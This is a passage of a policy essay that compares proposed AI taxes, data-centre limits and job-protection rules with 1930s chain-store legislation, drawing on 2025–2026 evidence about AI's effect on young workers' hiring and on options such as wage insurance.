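Chains could reduce a tax per shop by running fewer, larger shops. An AI developer could reduce a fixed tax per token just as easily, because it designs the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Putting twice as much text into each token would halve the tax without changing the product. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin doubts that anyone can say what one token is, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*.

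Irwin and colleagues accept that the token count for the same sentence varies between models and languages. They would set separate rates for each family of models and have cloud companies check the developers' counts. If the companies could not verify a count, the government would charge a standard amount based on average use, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model's internal workings. Irwin and colleagues also welcome tokenizers that use fewer tokens, since these save energy, but fewer tokens would also mean less tax revenue.

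Casar first wanted to tax both tokens and computing power, to stop companies from manipulating the count. His bill's use of market value is simpler and deals with repacked text. It also reduces the tax lost through bundling. Suppose a software company includes AI worth $90 million at market prices in its office programs, but records only $30 million as AI revenue. Three percent of its recorded revenue is $0.9 million and 2 percent of the token value is $1.8 million, so it pays $1.8 million. If it had recorded the full $90 million, it would have paid $2.7 million. The rule recovers half of the tax that bundling would otherwise avoid, provided that tax officials can work out what the tokens would have sold for.

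Open-weight models are a bigger gap. A press release from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), explains that a company running such a model would owe the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. A company could claim its model only helps its existing staff. Oil companies made a similar change on paper in the 1930s by leasing out their filling stations. Foreign developers are another gap, since a tax collected only from American developers would make foreign models cheaper by comparison.

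At 3 percent, neither gap would matter much. Companies already pay about five times as much for closed models as for open ones, so an extra 2 cents per million tokens would lead few of them to switch. The danger is at high rates. Casar's tax would rise with unemployment, so companies would have the most reason to avoid it when the government most needed the money. The 1930s give only moderate support for this prediction, because chains and oil companies had other reasons for what they did. The prediction would be wrong if token use moved to untaxed models no faster after a large rise in the rate than before it.

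A tax on each automated task, as in the layoff model, would be even harder to collect. An official would have to decide which tasks a person would otherwise have done. A new company that had never employed anyone in those tasks would have no jobs to count, so it could undercut an older company that had.

### Who would pay

Casar wants AI providers, not consumers, to bear the tax, but providers can raise prices to pass it on. Developers in close competition have thin margins and would have to pass on most of it. A monopolist would bear more, passing on only half of a fixed charge per unit in the simple case where sales fall steadily as the price rises.

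Few customers would notice a 3 percent tax on AI. It would add 0.03 percent to the costs of a company that spends 1 percent of its budget on AI, and someone with a $20-a-month chatbot subscription would pay at most 60 cents more each month. But AI companies could exaggerate the increase, as the chain stores did in California in 1936.

Many economists would tax only final use. In *Future tax policy*, an article based on work with Lee Lockwood, Korinek argues for separating AI services that people consume from AI that businesses invest in to produce other things. Irwin and colleagues agree, and would not tax a chatbot that one business sells to another. A tax on business inputs can accumulate at each stage of production and push companies towards worse methods. But exempting those inputs would also exempt an insurer that replaced its call-centre staff with AI, which Casar wants to tax. No single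 rate can achieve the different aims of these two designs.

### The case against a special tax

In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel complain that politicians are arguing about which tax to have before deciding what it is for. They expect an AI tax to slow adoption but not to raise enough to solve the government's debt problem, and they would reform capital taxation generally. In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, for the Tax Foundation, Muresianu would move towards taxing consumption and improve unemployment insurance, since both make sense whatever effects AI has.

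Supporters reply that the tax would remove an advantage AI already has, since an employer pays payroll tax on a worker's wages but none on the AI that does the same job. Weinberg chose 10 percent because it is close to the employer's payroll tax rate.

Both sides could agree to end special help such as tax breaks. Ramzanali counts $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025 for Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia. Not all of that went to AI, and some of it is only postponed tax, because one of the breaks lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment at once instead of over several years. The total is still about twenty times what a 3 percent levy on the leading developers would raise today. Removing a tax break also doesn't require a new definition of a token.

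### Public shares in AI companies

Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would leave the Treasury holding half the shares of each large AI company. If a company with 100 million shares paid the tax in new shares, it would have to issue another 100 million, and a founder's 20 percent stake would fall to 10 percent. The bill would also require companies with other lines of business to separate their AI work, and would tax only the AI business.

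Patman's federal chain store tax is the closest precedent in ambition. Both bills went far beyond the rates that other reformers wanted, but Patman's would have broken up the chains, while the AI bill would keep the companies whole and give the government half of each. It would be harder to avoid than a tax on shops or tokens, because companies couldn't reduce the government's share by changing their products. It would do nothing for competition between developers, and a government that owned half of the leading companies would have a reason to protect them from cheaper rivals.

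The bill has almost no chance of becoming law in the next two years. Its long-term prospects are less clear than those of Patman's bill were. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has agreed with Sanders that the public should have a stake in AI companies, and a sharp rise in unemployment could persuade many more people.

### Equal prices and equal access

An equal-price rule for AI would require a developer or cloud company to charge competing customers the same price for the same service. The Robinson-Patman Act already does this for goods, so it could apply to a chip maker that charged one buyer less than a competing buyer. The Act does not cover services, and access to a model or to rented computing power is probably a service.

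When small customers buy little in total, a seller under such a rule is more likely to extend a large buyer's discount to everyone than to withdraw it. That may be the case in AI, where a few heavy users seem to account for much of the spending, so small firms have a better chance of gaining than corner shops had. This is a guess, because most AI discounts are private. Invoices showing that small customers together buy as much as large ones would reverse this guess.

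Enforcement would be slow compared with the market. The government's case against the liquor distributor Southern Glazer's took 22 months from lawsuit to settlement. If AI prices kept falling 13-fold a year, the same work would cost about a hundredth as much after 22 months, and the court would be ruling on an outdated price.

A duty to supply customers would matter more than a duty to charge them equal prices. Robinson-Patman lets sellers choose their customers, so under a similar rule for AI, a cloud company short of chips could still turn small customers away. An equal-access rule would protect firms such as the makers of coding tools, which buy models from developers that also compete with them. But it would probably speed up automation, because Jackson and Kanik find that cheaper and more widely available AI displaces workers faster. An access rule would help small firms by spreading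 AI, whereas the chain laws tried to help them by slowing the growth of chain stores.

### Software that sets prices

States have begun to limit pricing software. A 2025 New York law bars landlords from using rent-coordinating software to set rents, and a California law in force since January 2026 forbids coercing a business into adopting a price recommended by shared software. Both laws aim to keep competitors from raising prices together.

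Fair trade laws stopped shops from cutting prices, which is the opposite of what these rules do, so the 1930s are a poor guide to them. They are a better guide to a broader ban on automated pricing. Software that matches a rival's price cut within minutes can push prices down online, as price cutters did among drugstores, so a ban could shelter less efficient sellers as minimum prices did. The evidence for this is weak, because the same software can also discourage price cuts once sellers learn that a cut never wins them customers for long. Comparing prices before and after a ban, in a market where sellers do not share data, would test the prediction.

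### Limits on data centres

Data-centre limits are the one kind of restriction that American voters have adopted in large numbers. In 2026 they had decided 47 local measures by 13 November, and 46 of the results limited building (McCauley, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, 2026). Forty-one of the votes took place on 3 November in ten states, the largest group of such votes on record (Montminy, *Data Centers on the Ballot*, 2026). On 8 December, Hollis, Maine, votes on a temporary ban.

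Residents of Clarksville, Arkansas, forced a referendum, set for 1 December, on two council decisions that authorised up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre. The vote was about the financing and a local tax deal, and did not directly decide whether the company could build.

Voters worried about energy bills, land use and local control, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). These are good reasons to limit data center construction, but none of them is about concentration. The closest precedents are zoning rules against large shops, which didn't reliably protect small firms and often protected the large shops already there.

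A data centre is also easier to move than a shop. Residents of a town that refuses one can still use the same chatbots, whereas refusing a supermarket leaves them with one fewer place to buy food. While most places still allow building, it is fairly certain that companies refused by one town will build in other towns or countries. Owners of existing data centres will probably gain, because newcomers will find it harder to build. If bans spread enough to slow the growth of total computing capacity, the effect would be larger. Computing power would become more expensive, which would hurt developers that rent it before those that own it.

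National taxes on data centres have a similar weakness. Tax Foundation writers and the Cato Institute's Scott Lincicome, both quoted by Leddy, warn that such measures would send investment overseas. Salinas's tax has a threshold of 1 megawatt, but few AI companies could escape it by splitting their sites, since a large AI data centre uses hundreds of megawatts. The tax is light, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, and Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year.

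### Courts and voters

A federal tax on AI revenue would probably survive in court, because Congress has wide power to tax sales. Sanders's tax is less secure because opponents could argue that a tax on owning shares is a "direct" tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population.

Since the 1930s the Supreme Court has become more willing to let states treat businesses differently, as its 1973 decision on North Dakota's pharmacies showed, but a state AI tax would face other problems. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 bars states from taxing online commerce more heavily than similar offline commerce, and the Justice Department is under orders to challenge state AI laws. A state tax aimed only at AI therefore faces years of litigation, and payments could be suspended in the meantime, as A&P's were in Vermont.

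Taxes on AI start with about as much public support as chain taxes did. Ramzanali cites two surveys. In one, 64 percent of voters in the main battleground states favoured new taxes on AI and large technology companies. In the other, conducted for a campaign group, 69 percent of working-class voters supported taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI. California's chain tax began with similar support, but voters rejected it after three months of heavy advertising. Colorado's voters kept a milder tax that paid for old-age pensions.

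Two votes are weak evidence, but they suggest that a modest AI tax could survive a well-funded campaign if the money had a popular use. They also suggest that a heavy tax would struggle once opponents told people it would raise their bills. Casar's jobs programme and Weinberg's fund for displaced workers both offer voters a benefit to defend. Data-centre limits have done better, because voters expect the limits to lower their bills and the companies have found no equivalent of the chains' slogan.

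The immediate obstacle is President Donald Trump, who has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules for AI. Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could instead attach AI rules to bills that Congress must pass every year. Congress did something similar in 1937, when it exempted fair trade contracts from antitrust law by adding the exemption to a tax bill for the District of Columbia.

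## What does the record predict for rules that protect incumbent workers from AI?

The laws of the 1930s protected shop owners and wholesalers, and many organised shop workers sided with the chains. The period therefore gives no direct evidence of what happens when a law protects workers from a new technology, but it does show that protecting a business is different from protecting its workers. Later restrictions, such as France's zoning law, also favoured people already in a trade over those trying to enter it. That matters for AI because the evidence up to autumn 2026 suggests that employers have mostly cut back on hiring young people while older staff have kept their jobs, and most of the rules that unions and legislators have proposed would protect the older staff.

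### What AI has done to jobs so far

The largest body of evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in the ADP data from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could do or speed up. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs grew by about 4 percent.

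Between 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the occupations more exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the rest. That left the number in the more exposed occupations 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. The losses came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and they were in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them. Employment held steady or grew where people use it to help with a task.

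French figures show a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, a study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, compared permanent hires in more and less exposed occupations. Hiring of young people fell further in the more exposed ones, and the gap narrowed with age, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent hires of young people a year. But fewer contracts ended too, and firms that used AI intensively had about the same total employment as other firms.

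Statistics Canada, by contrast, found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures. Its study, reported in CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026), used labour force surveys from 2006 to August 2026. Young people were finding it harder to get work, but hiring had fallen more in the jobs that AI affects least.

| Country | Age group | Measure | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
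|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22–25 | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 | −11% | +10% |
| France | 21–29 | Change in permanent hires since November 2022 | −28.3% | −7.5% |
| Canada | 15–29 | Hiring rate, six months before November 2022 and before August 2026 | 3.2% to 3.0% | 4.0% to 3.3% |

The studies differ partly because they count different people. The Canadian group includes teenagers, many of whom probably work in shops and restaurants, where AI matters little and other problems matter more. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the Canadian study, points to American tariffs and sharp changes in immigration. Hiring in coding jobs fell from 2.5 to 1.9 percent, which looks like an effect of AI, but it had been above 5 percent around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic.

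The American result has weaknesses too. The gap between exposed and less exposed jobs shrinks when the analysis accounts for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data, which include few firms with under ten employees. Some of the trends also began before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, but it has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms. The Bank of Canada also found that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations had more trouble finding work after 2019, while workers in those occupations lost or left jobs about as often as workers elsewhere. This supports the American account that the change comes through hiring, but not its timing.

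Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025) found in *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* that French firms increased their staff and sales after adopting AI, though jobs fell where firms used it for administrative work. Some of that growth may have come at the expense of rivals. According to Genre and Parpais, about 7,000 French firms surveyed in early 2026 expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. They did not expect to cut their prices much, so customers might gain little from the savings.

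AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some occupations in the United States and France, but it is unlikely to have caused mass unemployment anywhere by mid-2026. Agents have improved quickly since then, and layoffs could follow. For now, a rule against dismissing staff would address layoffs, which are a smaller part of the problem than reduced hiring.

### Human operators in driverless trucks

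California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained human operator in every self-driving truck over 10,000 pounds, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. In 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed allowing these trucks on public roads without an operator after their makers completed several stages of testing. Texas already allowed driverless freight, and the company Aurora began runs between Dallas and Houston that spring.

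A rule requiring a human operator would be much harsher than any chain store tax that took effect. Louisiana's highest fee offset about a seventh of the chains' price advantage. The trucking industry estimates that driver pay and benefits are about two-fifths of the cost of running a truck, so a rule that kept a person in the cab would remove most of the reason to buy a driverless one. The chain store taxes are therefore a poor guide to how large the rule's effect would be, but the branch banking laws, which were also severe, suggest that it could work for decades in states that enforced it.

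A trucking company cannot serve a California shop without using California roads, so it could not escape a state rule requiring human drivers the way oil companies escaped chain-store laws by leasing filling stations to their managers. It could still run a driverless truck to the state line and hand the trailer to a human driver there, which would move some jobs from long routes to short ones near the border.

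The rule would protect the job but not its pay, because a company could still hire an "operator" to watch the road for less than a driver earned, unless a union contract set the wage. It would also shelter existing trucking companies from driverless-truck companies. Shippers would pay for this first and shoppers later, in amounts too small for most shoppers to notice, which would make a campaign against it like the one the chains ran in California harder to win.

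### Bans on AI therapists and nurses

In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from using AI to provide therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may still use it for tasks such as scheduling and, with the patient's consent, notes. Nevada passed a related law that year. Oregon reserved titles such as "registered nurse" for humans, and a California law that took effect in January 2026 forbids AI products from implying that a licensed professional is giving the advice.

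The title laws don't stop AI from doing the work. A hospital in Oregon may use software to phone patients after surgery as long as nobody calls the software a nurse. The laws protect patients from being misled but do very little for nurses' jobs.

The Illinois ban on AI therapy is closer to North Dakota's rule that pharmacists must own pharmacies, which has kept most chains out for decades. But a chatbot doesn't need premises in the state, so an Illinois resident can still describe a panic attack to a general chatbot run from elsewhere. The law applies more easily to companies that sell therapy than to those conversations. Some demand will probably move to general chatbots, which may be less suited to therapy than the products the law removed.

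The Illinois law is easier to defend as a health measure than Pennsylvania's 1927 drugstore law was, because it regulates who gives the treatment rather than who owns the business. If AI therapy is often harmful, the law benefits patients. If AI therapy becomes as good as an average therapist, the law will mostly hurt people who cannot afford a therapist or who face a long wait. Those people are as hard to identify as the French workers whom unbuilt supermarkets would have hired.

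### Staffing minimums

California has required hospitals to have a minimum number of nurses since 2004, including one for every five patients on general medical and surgical wards. A hospital there cannot use AI to run such a ward with one nurse for ten patients. Long Beach, California, adopted a rule in 2025 requiring grocery stores and drugstores to have one employee for every three self-checkout machines.

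Unlike most job protection, a staffing minimum of this kind protects a number of posts rather than particular people. When a nurse retires, the hospital has to hire another, so newcomers benefit as well as current staff. Given the evidence on young workers, this is the strongest argument for such rules.

Employers can still adjust whatever the rule does not count. A hospital could cut clerks and nursing aides, for whom no minimum applies. Some Long Beach shops closed their self-checkout lanes, which may create work for cashiers but can also mean longer queues. Similarly, when Britain limited large stores, its big grocers opened small ones. A fixed minimum can also hurt a small firm more than a chain, because a shop with six machines and few customers pays for the same two employees as a busy shop with six machines.

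### Union contracts

The Writers Guild of America won limits on AI in the three-year contract that ended its 2023 strike. Studios could not treat AI as a writer or require writers to use it, and had to tell writers when material given to them came from AI. The contract also set a minimum number of writers for many television series, which rose with the number of episodes. That year, screen actors won a rule requiring studios to get their consent and pay them for the use of their digital copies.

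These clauses bind only companies that sign them. A studio can commission fewer series or buy a programme made abroad, and viewers can watch videos from people who never joined a union. Chain store taxes had a similar weakness because they stopped at state borders. The actors' clause gives each performer a digital copy to license, so it can survive even if studios use AI heavily. It is worth most to actors whose faces audiences already know. An unknown actor who loses a part to an AI-generated character has no copy to license, though the union won a right to notice and a chance to bargain in such cases.

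Dockworkers have the strongest position, because ships need ports and one union, the International Longshoremen's Association, covers most container ports from Maine to Texas. Its contract, which members ratified in February 2025 and which runs until September 2030, bans fully automated terminals and allows partly automated equipment with job guarantees. Importers pay the extra cost and can pass it on, and a port operator has few places to move the work.

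Dockworkers on the West Coast made a different bargain in 1960. Their union stopped resisting changes to the work rules and the machines that made container shipping possible. In return, employers agreed to pay about $29 million over five and a half years to fund early retirement and a guaranteed income when work was short. The deal covered fully registered members but left out most of the lower-ranked "B" men, who did much of the same work.

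### Layoff notices that name AI

American employers with 100 or more workers generally have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. In March 2025 New York added a checkbox to its layoff notice form for employers to indicate whether automation, including AI, contributed. No company checked it in the first few months. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed a bill that would make large companies report AI-related layoffs, and jobs left unfilled because of AI, to the Labor Department every quarter.

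Employers have reasons both to understate and to overstate AI's role in job cuts. Some want to avoid blame, while others want investors to think they are modernising. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recount that when the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, its head, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many roles unnecessary. The French Treasury's economics department, DG Trésor, warns that companies sometimes use AI as cover for redundancies they would have made anyway.

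Requiring employers to give notice doesn't forbid anything, so it costs customers little and keeps no new company out. Its value depends on what officials learn from it. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into chain stores remains useful because its staff checked actual prices and costs. If employers only tick a box, officials have nothing to check, and they would learn more from payroll records. The count of unfilled jobs in the Hawley-Warner bill would measure the right thing, though employers could easily disguise the true number.

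### The case for slowing down

Extra time helps workers whose jobs are disappearing. Suppose a firm employs 1,000 clerks and, with AI, needs only about 600. If it cuts the jobs at once, it dismisses 400 people, who all look for similar work in the same town in the same month. If 8 percent of the clerks leave voluntarily each year and the firm does not replace them, it gets down to 606 in six years without dismissing anyone.

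Several economic models support a temporary tax on automation. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) models workers who chose a routine occupation when they were young and can no longer change. The best policy in that model is to tax robots until those workers retire, then drop the tax because younger people can choose other work. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, displaced workers take a long time to find new work and cannot borrow enough to live on meanwhile, and companies ignore this when they automate. Slowing automation therefore makes the whole economy better off, even if the government does not care about inequality.

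The right tax in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's layoff model could also fall over time if the revenue pays for retraining that helps workers recover more of their income, because each layoff would then reduce other companies' sales by less. The figures below are for ten companies, a $100 task and workers who spend half their wages on the industry's products.

| Share of lost income that workers recover | Spending lost per automated task | Best tax per task |
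|---|---|---|
| 30% | $35 | $31.50 |
| 60% | $20 | $18.00 |
| 90% | $5 | $4.50 |

The result depends on whether the retraining works. Bayraktar finds that the same amount of automation leads to much higher consumption if it helps low-skilled workers move up than if it prevents them from doing so.

The evidence of 2026 fits the first of these models badly. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that older workers lose and younger ones adapt, but in the payroll data younger workers have lost more than older ones. A tax phased out as today's staff retired would last longest for the group that has lost least. The clerk example shows the same problem, because the firm avoids dismissals by hiring no clerks for six years. French employers similarly cut permanent hiring while fewer contracts ended. The models would fit better if AI began to displace experienced staff in large numbers.

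Temporary protection also tends to outlast its purpose, because the people who benefit from it have a reason to defend it. California's fair trade law lasted 44 years, and Michigan was still collecting its chain store tax 25 years after passing it. A tax meant to phase out would need falling rates and an end date in the law from the start, and a later legislature could still extend it.

### Whether protected shops used their time

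The argument for delay depends on people using the time to adapt. Many independent grocers adapted by joining voluntary chains, but mostly before the chain taxes began. The taxes were also too light to give shopkeepers much time, so they are a poor test of what stronger protection would do.

Longer protection has had mixed results. Single-office banks had decades free from branch competition and still failed in large numbers in the 1930s. After Japan loosened its controls on large shops, small shops did about as well where a large shop opened as where none did. They may have used their protected years well, or the law may never have made much difference. In Sacramento, a year after fair trade ended, most shop managers did not want it back, which suggests that many had adapted or had never needed it.

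Workers have less control over adapting than shopkeepers had. A grocer could join a buying group and repaint the shop while continuing to trade. If a law protects a driver's job for five more years, the driver spends those years driving and ends them with no more training, unless somebody pays for it and gives time off to do it. Delay is therefore likely to help older workers who can reach retirement in that time, but to help younger ones only if it comes with other support, such as paid training. The 1960 dock agreement fits this view, since it gave older members money to retire on and did not try to preserve the old way of loading ships.

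### Paying the losers directly

Wage insurance pays workers part of the difference when they lose a job and take a worse-paid one. The United States ran a small scheme for people who had lost jobs to foreign trade. It covered workers aged 50 or over whose new job paid no more than $50,000 a year, and paid them half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone who went from $50,000 to $40,000 received $5,000 a year.

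Hyman, Kovak and Leive measured the effect by comparing displaced workers just over the eligibility age of 50 with those just under it. The older group, who were eligible, returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. This is better evidence on protecting people from economic change than anything from the 1930s, although it comes from workers of about one age in trades hurt by imports. AI could eliminate many similar jobs at once, in which case searching faster would help less.

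Whether compensation is cheaper than protection depends on what the worker's next job pays. Suppose a clerk earns $50,000 and AI can do the job for $15,000. A law that keeps the clerk in the job costs the employer or its customers $35,000 a year for as long as it lasts. Without the law, that money could compensate the clerk for a loss of up to $35,000 a year.

| Pay in the clerk's next job | Clerk's yearly loss | Saving left after full compensation |
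|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $10,000 | $25,000 |
| $25,000 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| $15,000 | $35,000 | Nothing |
| No job | $50,000 | $15,000 short |

If a displaced clerk can earn more in another job than the AI costs, everyone can come out ahead, and a law that keeps the old job wastes money. If displaced workers can find almost no work, the saving from AI is too small to make up their loss, and the case for slowing down is much stronger. Shopkeepers in 1933 were closer to the second case. Few of them closed, because there was hardly any other work, so a payment that depended on finding a new job would have done little for them.

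Someone also has to fund the compensation, and the employer who saves the $35,000 has no reason to offer it. A 3 percent levy on what businesses pay the leading AI developers would currently raise about $3.7 billion a year, enough to give 740,000 people $5,000 each. Mallory McMorrow's plan in Michigan would have put the money from a token tax into an AI Workforce Reinvestment Fund, as Wossnig notes. But such funds are easy to close. The trade scheme stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022 after Congress let its authority lapse, while the Robinson-Patman Act, which needs no budget to remain law, is 90 years old. Workers who doubt that the payments will last have good reason to prefer a rule that keeps their jobs.

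Money also doesn't address the complaint that North Dakota's merchants made to Senator Nye, which was about the kind of work they would do. A truck driver may likewise value the job beyond its pay. But other people also want such work, and a rule that protects only current drivers does nothing for them.

Wage insurance misses the same people, because someone who has never had a job has no old wage to insure. A subsidy for first jobs in the exposed occupations would reach them. It would also pay for some hires that employers would have made anyway, so a government should try it in some regions first and compare hiring there with hiring elsewhere.
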